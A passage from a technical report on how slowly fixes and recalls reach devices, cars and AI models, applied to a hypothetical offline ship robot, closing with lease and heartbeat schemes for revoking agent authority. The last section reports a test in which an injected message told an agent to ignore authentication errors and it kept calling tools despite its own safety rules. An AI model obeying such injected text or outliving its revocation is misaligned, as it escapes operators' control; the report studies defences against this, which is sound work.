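*Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes for flaws in Linux, the open-source system underneath Android, to Google's Pixel phones. The fixes reached Google's common Android version of Linux in a median of 21.5 days, but took a median of 181 days to reach the Pixel firmware. The 181-day figure comes from only eight cases. In nine others, the phones still had no fix after a median of at least 154 days, so the typical wait is probably longer. All of this delay came before any owner could install the update.

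The ship's robot waits almost 22 days on average for a link, which would add only about an eighth to a delay of 181 days. For a fault in the robot's operating system, a slow maker could therefore matter more than the lack of a network. A rule set should be quicker to fix because the publisher writes it and doesn't have to wait for anyone else's code.

*Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) studied flaws in the chips inside Android phones. Updates reached users a median of 71 days after a flaw became public, and some took more than eight months. Forty-one percent of the flaws never appeared in any changelog. Makers may have fixed some of these without announcing it, but owners cannot tell.

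Organisations then take weeks to install what the makers offer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, in which 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of the flaws weren't fully fixed, that median can cover only completed fixes. The previous year's study looked separately at internet-facing equipment such as VPN gateways, where organisations had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

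Some devices never get the fix. In January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation (2026), which reports vulnerable systems to their owners, counted more than 10,000 Fortinet firewalls that still had a flaw published five and a half years earlier. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025) describes a Netgear router that stayed vulnerable for 13 years and whose last firmware dates from 2011.

More than two thirds of servers affected by flaws found in OpenSSL in 2002 were still vulnerable two weeks after the announcement, according to a survey cited in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026). *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) reports that one device maker took nearly 1,500 days to ship a critical OpenSSL fix. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) estimated that more than two million MikroTik routers were vulnerable to most of the 22 flaws then known, all of which a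 simple update would have fixed.

### Five measurements

Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, collected 3,569 firmware images for 566 router and camera models from eight brands, ran them in an emulator and attacked them with 54 publicly known exploits. At least one exploit worked on 312 models (55%). On 181 models, an attack that nobody had reported for that model worked even on the newest firmware, so owners who installed every update were still vulnerable. A search on ZoomEye, which indexes internet-connected devices, found about 1.04 million devices of these models online.

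The emulator's results were sometimes wrong. Of the 60 unreported attacks the researchers checked by hand, 13 hadn't triggered the intended flaw, though nine of those had uncovered a different bug. We also can't tell from the study how long it took for half the devices to get a fix, because the researchers tested what makers had released, not what owners had installed.

Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, tracked the number of vulnerable systems over 30 months, using daily counts from Shodan, a similar search engine. For most flaws that attackers were known to exploit, the number fell slowly and then began to level off. Kopriva attributes the few sharp drops to people retiring old systems, for example after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013. The counts are rough because Shodan recognised at most 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws on the US list and could misjudge whether a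 system was vulnerable.

Similar evidence exists for AI software. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the IPv4 internet daily for the year up to February 2026 and found Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, at 152,137 addresses. The share of servers running a version without the fix for one flaw fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, which looks like steady patching.

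But when the researchers followed individual addresses, they found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the vulnerable ones had moved to a fixed version by the end, across five flaws. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran an old version. A server that updated and also changed its address would count as having disappeared, so the true update rate may be somewhat higher. The overall share of vulnerable servers fell mainly because new servers arrived with newer software, so a robot fleet that buys few new machines can't expect the same improvement.

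*RPKI* (2024) studied programs that check whether internet routes are genuine. These programs regularly fetch data from servers around the world, so the researchers set up one such server and logged the version number of each program that contacted it. Of these programs, 41.2% were vulnerable to at least one severe flaw published more than a year earlier. A robot publisher could check its fleet the same way, but this would miss every robot that hadn't contacted its server.

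Hospital infusion pumps are the closest match to a robot with a rule set. A pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein and warns the nurse when a setting is outside the dose limits stored in its drug library. Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, studied wireless pumps at three hospitals in 2015 and 2016. Each new library took at least 6 days to reach half the pumps and at least 15 days to reach 80%. The hospitals issued a new library every 29 days on average, so the slowest fifth of the pumps used an old library for at least half of that time.

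| Study | Population | Method | Time until half had the fix | Still out of date or vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 566 router and camera models | Known attacks on emulated firmware | Not measured | 181 models (32%), even with the newest firmware |
| Kopriva | Internet-facing systems with flaws under attack | Search-engine counts over 30 months | Not calculated | No overall share |
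| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 addresses running Ollama | Daily scans for a year | Not reached, as at most 2.9% of vulnerable addresses updated | 9% to 41% of visible servers, depending on the flaw |
| *RPKI* | Programs that check internet routes | Version numbers logged by a server they contact | Not measured | 41.2% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Infusion pumps in three hospitals | Pump logs | At least 6 days | At least 16% of infusions used an old library |

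Some pumps also take a long time to update. *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) measured how long an old library stayed in use anywhere in a hospital group after its replacement came out. It found delays in 11 of 12 groups, with medians from 22 to 192 days and a maximum of 661. These figures are much higher than 6 days because they depend on the last pump to change, while the 6 days describe the faster half of the fleet. An operator withdrawing a dangerous rule needs to know how long the last device will take to update.

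### What makes a fleet slow

Makers rarely fix devices that they no longer support. Tay and colleagues studied cases in which a maker had publicly acknowledged a flaw in a particular model. Of the 54 cases that makers patched, 47 involved supported models, while 39 of the 53 unpatched cases involved unsupported ones. Among vulnerable devices visible online, about 1.88 million were no longer supported and about 60,800 still were. Most of the exploits in the study were more than four years old, which may make newer models look safer than they are.

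A longer support period helps only if the maker uses it to find and fix flaws. Of the 312 vulnerable models, 139 were still in support when an exploit that worked on them became public, and 109 of those never got a fix or a warning. A promise of support doesn't guarantee that the maker will check every model for a flaw.

Governments now treat unsupported equipment as a danger in itself. In February 2026, CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* that state-backed attackers use such equipment to break into networks. CISA uses "edge device" more narrowly than this report does, to mean routers, firewalls and other equipment at the boundary of an organisation's network. An accompanying directive gave US federal civilian agencies three months to list the affected equipment and a year to replace whatever was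 already out of support (Help Net Security, *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*).

In July, agencies from 12 countries warned that Russian state-backed hackers were attacking routers through weak passwords for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment (Maundrill, 2026, *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide*). The agencies urged owners to replace outdated equipment (Vargas, 2026, *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers*). But a new router with a weak password would be open to the same attack, so owners also have to correct the settings.

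Parts shared between brands also delay fixes. *Anchors that Don't Lift* (Badola, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traced the origins of 306 home and small-office devices sold under five brands and found that nearly 95% used chips from five suppliers. A chip supplier provides a development kit with its own version of Linux, and brands usually keep that version, even in later models. For 11 of the 40 kits studied, Linux's developers had stopped supporting the kit's version by the time the device came out. Even if a brand promises years of updates, it has to produce them itself or wait for the chip supplier. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) found that outside components were on average 1,948 days behind their latest version when makers released the firmware.

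Shared code also spreads faults between old and new models. Tay and colleagues found the same flaw in two Asus routers with nearly identical code. One router was out of support and the other was still supported, but the public report named only the older one. Likewise, if several brands of inspection robot use the same onboard computer, all their makers need to know about a fault found in one.

With automatic updates, a fix doesn't have to wait for the owner to install it. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023) found that 12 of 16 consumer devices seem to update themselves by default. An administrator has to fetch and install each new version of the route-checking programs by hand, which the researchers give as a reason so many are out of date. But a device can install only what its maker offers. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found that smart-home devices update more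 slowly than ordinary computers, and that makers' updates often don't bring them to the latest version. It couldn't determine how much of the delay came from makers and how much from owners.

Owners also forget they have a device, or never learn that it's vulnerable. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that checks people's devices for security problems. Of 417 users who chose to run a check and were told about a vulnerability, only 151 (36%) came back for another. Some of the others may have fixed the problem without returning.

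Hospitals can't always find the infusion pumps they own. In one well-run programme, described in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, 75% of the pumps typically get a new drug library within 72 hours. Staff then have to track down the pumps that are in storage, in ambulances or off-site. They may also not realise that a pump in front of them is out of date. In a survey of five health systems, *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* found that only 18% of respondents knew that a running pump might hold an old library. The researchers attributed this partly to how hard it is to find the version on the pump. A robot could show the version and date of its rules on its screen so the crew can check.

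### What the scans leave out

An internet-wide scan finds only devices that answer from a public address. Tay and colleagues say their counts are probably far too low because most home devices are behind a router that hides them or aren't connected at all. The ship's robot and hatch controllers would never appear in such a scan. When a device drops out of a scan, the owner may have replaced it, put it behind a firewall, or taken it offline with its old software still running.

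The scans can't show whether the devices they miss are better or worse maintained. Someone who leaves an AI server open to the whole internet may also be careless about updates, so servers behind a firewall could be better maintained than those Xu and colleagues counted. A shipping company whose ships call at port monthly, with an engineer responsible for updates, could also do better than the owners of home routers. The optimistic bound therefore holds only when comparing the same device under the same owner, with and without a link. Some offline fleets may still get fixes sooner than some online ones.

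Scans that go by version numbers can also overstate the danger. Makers of small devices remove the parts of Linux they don't need, and a flaw in a missing part does no harm. When Badola and colleagues looked for the vulnerable code itself, they found almost 99% fewer flaws than earlier studies that relied on the version number.

Security flaws may also matter less on a device that is offline. A remote attacker can reach a connected router, but attacking a robot in a ballast tank before the ship docks would require a memory stick, a maintenance socket or another machine on board. The risk returns when the robot, months behind on fixes, joins a port network that anyone might be using. It should accept connections only from its update server until it has installed the missing fixes.

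### Harm without an attacker

An offline robot is still at risk from an outdated rule, such as version 12's gas limit, even if no one attacks it. Suppose the robot enters four tanks a day, and one gas reading in 200 falls between the new limit and the old one. On a 50-day voyage, it will make an average of one entry that the new rules would have prevented. A fleet of 100 such robots would make about 100.

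At each of the three hospitals Hsu and colleagues studied, staff programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps with an outdated library. The researchers put the resulting false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27% in the three hospitals. They also found two infusions, one of the anaesthetic propofol and one of potassium chloride, for which the pump should have given a warning but didn't. Neither patient was harmed, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government.

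An old limit can therefore be too strict or too loose. On the ship, a limit that is too strict would keep the robot out of safe tanks, and the crew might start ignoring its refusals. A limit that is too loose is more dangerous on the robot than on a pump. The pump uses its limits only to determine when to warn a nurse, who chooses the dose and may notice a mistake. The robot applies the limit and drives into the tank by itself, perhaps with nobody watching.

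## How much of a fleet does an emergency recall reach?

When a car in the United States has a safety defect, its maker must tell the owners, offer a free repair and report how many cars it has repaired to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. These reports are an unusually good record of how far a recall gets when the maker is trying to reach everybody. Nobody has to keep a similar count of fixes to home routers. Several recent car recalls concern driving software, so they closely match a recall of the ship's robot.

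### How a vehicle recall works

A recall starts when the maker or NHTSA decides that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the next steps. The maker notifies NHTSA within five working days and writes to owners by first-class mail. For most recalls the owner then takes the car to a dealer, though makers can fix some faults over the air, by sending the car new software wirelessly. Federal law doesn't require private owners to get the repair.

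The completion rate is the share of recalled vehicles that the maker has repaired by a given date. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) gives the formula:

Completion rate = 100 × vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise gone)

If a maker recalls 1,000 cars, learns that owners have scrapped 50 and repairs 760, the rate is 80% (760 of the remaining 950). Cars that a dealer inspected and found to be in order count as repaired. NHTSA can't verify the makers' figures, and the rate doesn't measure whether the repair works.

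Major carmakers' recalls from 2014 to 2018 had an average completion rate of 59.8% after five quarters. Rates were much lower for older cars. In recalls issued in 2013, owners brought in 88% of new Toyota Camrys but only 37% of those from the 2003 model year. Very large recalls also pulled the average down. Subaru's rate for 2015 was 29%, or 85% excluding the recall of Takata air bags, which affected so many carmakers that replacement parts ran short.

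### Over the air or in the workshop

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 covers recalls that had reached eight quarters of reporting, or about two years. The table shows some of the larger ones and a few small Tesla recalls.

| Recall | Fault | Repair | Vehicles | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 22V702 | Windows that could pinch | Over the air | 1,096,762 | 99.3% |
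| Tesla 23V085 | Self-driving software | Over the air | 362,758 | 96.5% |
| Tesla 22V844 | Tail lamps | Over the air | 321,628 | 98.3% |
| General Motors 22V903 | Daytime running lights | Over the air or at a dealer | 740,108 | 96.7% |
| Tesla 23V488 | Seat belts | Workshop | 15,869 | 87.4% |
| Tesla 23V130 | Seat bolts | Workshop | 3,470 | 74.3% |
| Tesla 23V235 | Suspension | Workshop | 422 | 69.4% |
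| Honda 23V431 | Rear camera | Workshop | 1,209,673 | 84.0% |
| General Motors 23V339 | Child-seat anchors | Workshop | 668,187 | 79.3% |
| Ford 23V162 | Brake hoses | Workshop | 1,280,726 | 39.2% |

NHTSA warns against comparing recalls or makers in this way, because parts shortages and delays hold up some repairs. Rates also vary with the vehicle's age and type and the subject of the recall. Ford's brake-hose recall covered cars up to ten years old, so the need for a workshop visit can't explain the whole gap between 39% and 99%.

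Comparing Tesla's recalls with each other removes some of these differences. On the list, five recalls that Tesla fixed over the air reached about 98.6% of 1.87 million cars in total, and five that needed a workshop reached about 85% of 21,000. The comparison is still rough, because the workshop recalls were much smaller and dealt with different faults. The over-the-air recalls also missed about 26,000 cars, which is more than the workshop recalls covered in total.

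GAO identified five main factors that affect whether owners get a recalled car repaired. Owners put off the repair if it takes time or leaves them without a car, and they are less likely to act on a defect that doesn't sound dangerous. Some never hear of the recall because the manufacturer has an old address. Others give up while waiting for parts. Older cars are the least likely to be repaired, partly because their owners have often stopped using the manufacturer's dealers.

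NHTSA officials told GAO that completion rates for over-the-air recalls are very high because the repair needs no parts and hardly any effort from the owner. On the ship, many of the obstacles to conventional recalls remain. The chief engineer has to hear about the new rules, believe they matter, find a memory stick and interrupt the robot's work. If the ship has been sold, the publisher may be writing to the wrong company.

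### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs a driver's constant supervision. NHTSA had found at least 13 crashes involving deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it sent out new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) tracks the installations:

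| End of quarter | Cars with the fix | Completion rate | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

The Autopilot fix spread quickly for a car recall. When Tesla recalled 487 cars whose air bags might tear, it had repaired only 66% after four quarters, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026). But more than 200,000 cars still lacked the Autopilot fix over three months after that recall began, and progress slowed as the total neared 100%. Tesla fixed 1,858 cars in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace the rest would take more than three years.

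Some of the missing cars may no longer exist. Over the two years, Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for a fleet of two million with models going back to 2012. Subtracting any such cars would raise the completion rate. A robot publisher faces the same uncertainty about robots that never report back.

NHTSA soon doubted whether the fix worked. In April 2024, it closed its original investigation, concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in some circumstances, and opened a new inquiry into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. A letter to Tesla the following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the five parts of the fix:

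- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that accidentally overriding the steering also switches off cruise control and the driver notices the car slowing
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
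- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models

The first of these was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, and a driver could switch it off, even while driving. Five of the 20 crashes followed an accidental steering override, the problem this option addresses. In nine others the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost traction. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

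We can't judge how much the fix helped from the count of twenty crashes alone, because it isn't adjusted for how far people drove. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the fix. A robot publisher would need similar records, such as the number of tank entries and gas alarms under each version of the rules.

NHTSA has accepted other remote fixes. In April 2026, Electrek reported that the agency had closed an investigation of Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla drive itself to its owner at low speed. NHTSA had recorded 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. It judged that six software updates had dealt with the problem.

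### Fleets with one operator

A company that runs its own cars doesn't need to persuade any owners. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and within days Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. When it recalled 950 cars in November, its driverless cars were already parked, so passers-by were safe from the fault before Cruise finished installing the fix.

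Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has an even stronger record of installing updates. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 cars that might hit chains and gates, but it had already corrected the software on the whole fleet months earlier. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that it recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. These cars would slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

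Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, before it filed the recall. But Coglianese (2026) writes in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA later reviewed, in which cars passed school buses, happened after that date. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy on 9 November 2026.

The robot's replacement model could fail in the same way. It might read the publisher's test pictures of gauges correctly and still misread a gauge in a badly lit hold, so the publisher needs to keep collecting reports after the last robot has updated.

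Waymo has also withdrawn a single permission, freeway driving, while it works on a fix. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was issued because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signaled them to, and the other because they had driven into closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and Waymo had no final fix, so it kept them off freeways altogether (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

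The robot's publisher could likewise ban all tank entries as soon as it learned that the gas sensor was unreliable, and work out the correct limit afterwards. Meanwhile, the robot could keep inspecting the open holds. A robotaxi, however, is usually in contact with its operator and returns to a depot. A manufacturer that owns its robots and leases them to shipping companies has the same authority over them as Waymo has over its robotaxis, but it can't call a robot back from the middle of the ocean.

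### A faulty update sent to everyone

If a system can update a whole fleet within an hour, a flawed update can break the fleet just as quickly. *The Upsides And Downsides Of Over-The-Air Software Updates For Modern Cars* (Clougher, 2026) lists flawed downloads among the drawbacks of remote updates. The best-known failure of this kind affected ordinary computers.

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and starts before most other software. On 19 July 2024, the company sent it a small file describing new signs of an attack. The file relied on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at each restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these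 included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that already had it. Many crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Machines that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes never received the file. A robot at sea would have avoided it too, but one that picked up the file in port might have been useless until a technician came aboard.

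CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But its small detection files went to everyone at once. The company's automatic checker should have caught the mistake, but it was faulty too. A robot publisher could easily decide to send rule sets to every robot at once, because a rule set is also a small data file and seems less risky than new software.

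In a staged release, the publisher sends an update to a small group, checks the results and then extends it to the rest. If a fault affects a share *p* of robots, the chance that a test group of *n* robots reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. CrowdStrike's fault crashed nearly every machine that loaded the file, so a handful of test machines would have been enough to reveal it. If a fault affects one robot in 200, a test group of 20 would reveal it less than 10% of the time, and the publisher would need about 600 robots for a 95% chance.

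Testing also delays the update, which matters in an emergency. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots makes two tank entries a day that the new gas limit would forbid. Waiting a day for test results then means about two more dangerous entries. That delay is probably worth accepting to avoid a fault that disables all 100 robots, but a month's delay wouldn't be. A month is realistic if the test robots are on ships, because a robot that updates just before a 50-day leg can't report a problem until the leg ends. The publisher should therefore test each update on a few robots kept ashore, with the same hardware and sensors as the rest of the fleet.

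An order to stop is the same in every emergency, so the publisher can test it thoroughly in advance and send it to the whole fleet at once, without waiting for these tests.

The robot can survive a bad update at sea by keeping its previous software in a second storage area and returning to it if the new version fails to start. This conflicts with the counter that blocks rollbacks unless the robot raises its stored version number only after the new software has started and passed its own tests. The second copy helps with crashes like CrowdStrike's, but not with a new version that starts normally and then applies a wrong limit.

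### Models on a server and models on disk

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone by refusing requests. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an analysis that Lawfare published in October. The models were unavailable from 12 June until Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Customers didn't have to install anything to lose access or regain it, so a mistaken withdrawal is also easy to reverse.

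A robot that planned its work with one of these models would have lost its planner for 19 days. In the design that Meyer and Larmanjat recommend, it would have switched to a smaller local model and kept going. This fallback is useful when the network fails, but dangerous when somebody has withdrawn the large model because of a fault that the small one shares. The robot should therefore handle a refusal from the server differently from a lost connection.

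A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can later remove the original files but not the copies. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a language model, and took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required toxicity test. People had already downloaded the weights, and some reposted them elsewhere. These copies run without contacting Microsoft, so the company has no list of the machines running them and no way to send those machines a recall.

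The robot's model is somewhere in between. The weights are on its disk, but the manufacturer knows which robots it sold and can replace the weights at the next update. The update replaces only the copy inside the robot. If a crew member or a repair shop copies the files onto another machine, that copy is as hard to recall as WizardLM-2.

### Reaching a device without a link

If the robot's own connection can't deliver a recall, five other routes remain.

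| Route | What it can deliver | How the publisher learns the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service visit | Anything, including new keys and hardware | The technician reports it | Expensive, and the ship has to be within reach |
| Hand-carried media | Signed rules, keys or a new model | Somebody brings or sends back a record | Slow, and depends on whoever carries it |
| Broadcast | A stop order or a small rule set | It doesn't, without a separate reply | The robot may be out of range or inside a steel tank |
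| Notice to the owner or crew | Instructions for people | The recipient replies | The address may be wrong, or the recipient may ignore it |
| Physical collection | The device itself comes back | The device arrives | The owner has to give it up |

In an emergency, contacting the crew may be the quickest way to stop a robot on a cargo ship. Cargo ships on international voyages carry radio or satellite equipment for contacting the shore, even if the robot can't use it. The manufacturer can phone the ship's operator, who asks the captain to switch the robot off and remove its battery. The robot can get its new rules at the next port. This works only if the manufacturer knows which ship the robot is on, so it needs to keep a register and update it when a ship is sold.

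Persistent contact with owners helped the recall of Takata's faulty air-bag inflators reach a completion rate of almost 80%, although many of the cars were old. The inflators have killed 27 people and injured more than 400 in the United States, according to GAO. Carmakers contacted owners at least once a month by post, email, phone and social media, and offered loan cars, towing and repairs at the owner's home.

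Several makers told GAO that owners pay more attention to a letter from someone other than the maker. One reported that completion rates rose by 150% to 350% after state motor-vehicle departments sent the notices. Another said that mobile teams did 31% of its monthly repairs. These are the makers' own figures, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the owners would have gotten the repair anyway.

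Some states attach recall notices to a car's registration or inspection papers, so the owner hears about the recall during an appointment the law already requires. Surveyors also inspect ships regularly, and cargo ships generally need an inspection of the hull's underside at least every three years. A surveyor who also checked the version on the robot's screen could find robots the manufacturer had lost track of, though three years is far too long to wait for an urgent fix.

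Physical collection can work well when the danger is obvious and the maker offers something in return. After batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire in 2016, the company offered refunds and exchanges and recovered about 96% of the roughly three million it had sold. In the United States it also sent an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging. An industrial robot is heavier and harder to replace, and its owner may depend on it, so a manufacturer would probably have to supply a substitute before the owner would return the old one.

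Combining recall routes reaches fewer robots than their separate rates suggest. If a network update reaches 90% of robots and letters reach 70% of owners, together they would reach 97% of the fleet if their failures were unrelated. But a robot that misses its updates is often on a ship that has changed hands, so the letter goes to the previous owner.

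## Can an agent's authority end without a message reaching it?

If no recall message reaches a robot, its permission can still end on a date the publisher set before the robot left. Short-lived web certificates and leases work the same way. The publisher stops renewing the permission and waits for it to expire, without having to find the robot or get a reply.

### The original lease

The idea comes from file servers. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that kept local copies of shared files, which went out of date when someone changed the original. Their server handed out a lease with each file, lasting ten seconds, for example. During that time the workstation could use its copy without checking with the server, and the server needed approval from every leaseholder before it changed the file. If a workstation had crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for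 the lease to run out and then made the change.

If the robot's permission to enter tanks has a 30-day lease, the publisher ashore can conclude on day 31 that the permission has ended, even if nobody has heard from the ship. This conclusion is correct only if the robot's software obeys the lease and its clock is right.

Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous clock errors. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder keeps using a lease that has ended. If the server's clock runs fast, the server treats the lease as over too early. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. A robot without a clock battery stops counting time while it is switched off, so each day off adds a day to its lease. The publisher should wait for the lease term plus the largest plausible clock error before treating the lease as over.

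If the server states the lease as a duration, its clock and the robot's can disagree about the date as long as both run at about the right speed. This works well over a live link, where delivery takes milliseconds. But if the lease spends three weeks on a memory stick and the robot starts counting on arrival, the lease ends three weeks late, so a hand-carried lease needs an end date.

A shorter lease reduces the wait when its holder can't be reached, but it requires more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what it was when workstations asked every time. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended, so longer leases could reduce it only slightly more. But a workstation could renew with almost no effort, whereas the robot may have to wait until it reaches a port.

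### Choosing the length of a lease

Take an illustrative fleet whose devices make contact at random, once every 10 days on average, except for 5% that never make contact again. The chance that one of the others stays silent for *t* days is e^(−*t*/10). Thirty days after a revocation, the share of the fleet that hasn't heard about it is:

0.05 + 0.95 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.097, or 9.7%

Just over half of these devices will never hear. With a 30-day lease, the permission has ended on all of them by then.

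The lease also expires on devices that have done nothing wrong if the gap between contacts is longer than the lease. The table shows this drawback for devices that reconnect, assuming each contact renews the lease.

| Lease | Gaps that outlast it | Lapses per device | Time without permission | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 37% | About 13 a year | 134 days a year | 10 days |
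| 30 days | 5% | Nearly 2 a year | 18 days a year | 30 days |
| 60 days | 0.25% | One in 11 years | Less than a day a year | 60 days |
| 90 days | 0.01% | One in about 220 years | About an hour a year | 90 days |

Going from 30 days to 60 doubles the longest exposure but cuts the number of lapses by a factor of 20. In this fleet, most operators would probably accept the longer exposure.

The lease makes little difference to the devices that return. With a 30-day lease, their average exposure falls from 10 days to about 8, because most of them would have received the revocation before the lease expired. Almost all the benefit comes from the 5% of devices that never return, whose exposure would otherwise last as long as the hardware.

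Real ships don't make contact at random, so the lease, like the robot's certificate, has to cover the longest leg plus a reserve. For the robot's ship, that came to 75 days.

The publisher can set different lease lengths for different tasks. Gray and Cheriton's server could set a different term for each file and each workstation, down to zero for files that changed often. The robot could have a 75-day lease for inspecting open holds and a 20-day lease for entering tanks. It would then do no tank inspections during the last 30 days of a long leg, which is a loss to the shipping company, but a thief or a faulty gas limit could cause harm in the tanks for only 20 days instead of 75.

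Renewals can also go out to everyone at once. For files that many workstations used but that rarely changed, the server regularly broadcast an extension of all the leases. To change one of these files, it left the file out of the next broadcast and waited for its leases to expire. A publisher could do the same over a one-way satellite link, with a signed message that extends version 12 of the rules until a certain date. If version 12 proves dangerous, the publisher stops sending the extension, and the old rules expire on every robot by the same date, whether or not the robot receives news of the danger.

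### Heartbeats that last for seconds

Some agents can do serious damage in a few minutes, so a lease of weeks is far too long for them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a lease that lasts seconds. The setting is a data centre where a parent agent starts dozens of child agents to help it. If the operator shuts down the parent, the children may keep working with access tokens that are valid for an hour.

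Under this scheme, a child needs fresh evidence that its parent is still running. At the recommended setting it works as follows:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent divides the current time by 10 and rounds down. This gives the number of the current interval, or epoch. The parent hashes the number together with its public heartbeat key and signs the hash. The result is a heartbeat of about 168 bytes, which it sends to its children.
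2. When a child wants to use a tool, a program that guards the tool, called the verifier, sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the epoch and signature from its latest heartbeat.
3. The verifier subtracts the heartbeat's epoch from the current one. If the difference is more than three, it refuses.
4. The verifier checks the parent's signature on the heartbeat, the child's signature on the reply, and a hash in the child's credential that ties the child to this particular parent.

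The verifier needs a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, but no network connection. Once the parent stops issuing heartbeats, the last one expires and every child loses access.

The longest time that a child can keep acting, *W*, has a fixed limit:

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

Here *W*max is the greatest age that the verifier accepts (30 seconds), Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. With accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. The extra 10 seconds come from the rounding, because a heartbeat sent at the start of epoch 0 is acceptable until the end of epoch 3, 40 seconds later. If the verifier's clock is a second slow, the limit is 41 seconds.

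Deochake compares this with an hour for ordinary tokens, a 90-fold improvement. The improvement is 7.5-fold over certificates that last five minutes, which are also in use.

The tests used real agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a limit of 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, five agents with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none afterwards. In another test, an attacker's message told an agent to ignore all authentication errors, and the agent made 20 more calls despite safety rules in its own software. With heartbeats, the verifier refused all ten of the agent's attempts.

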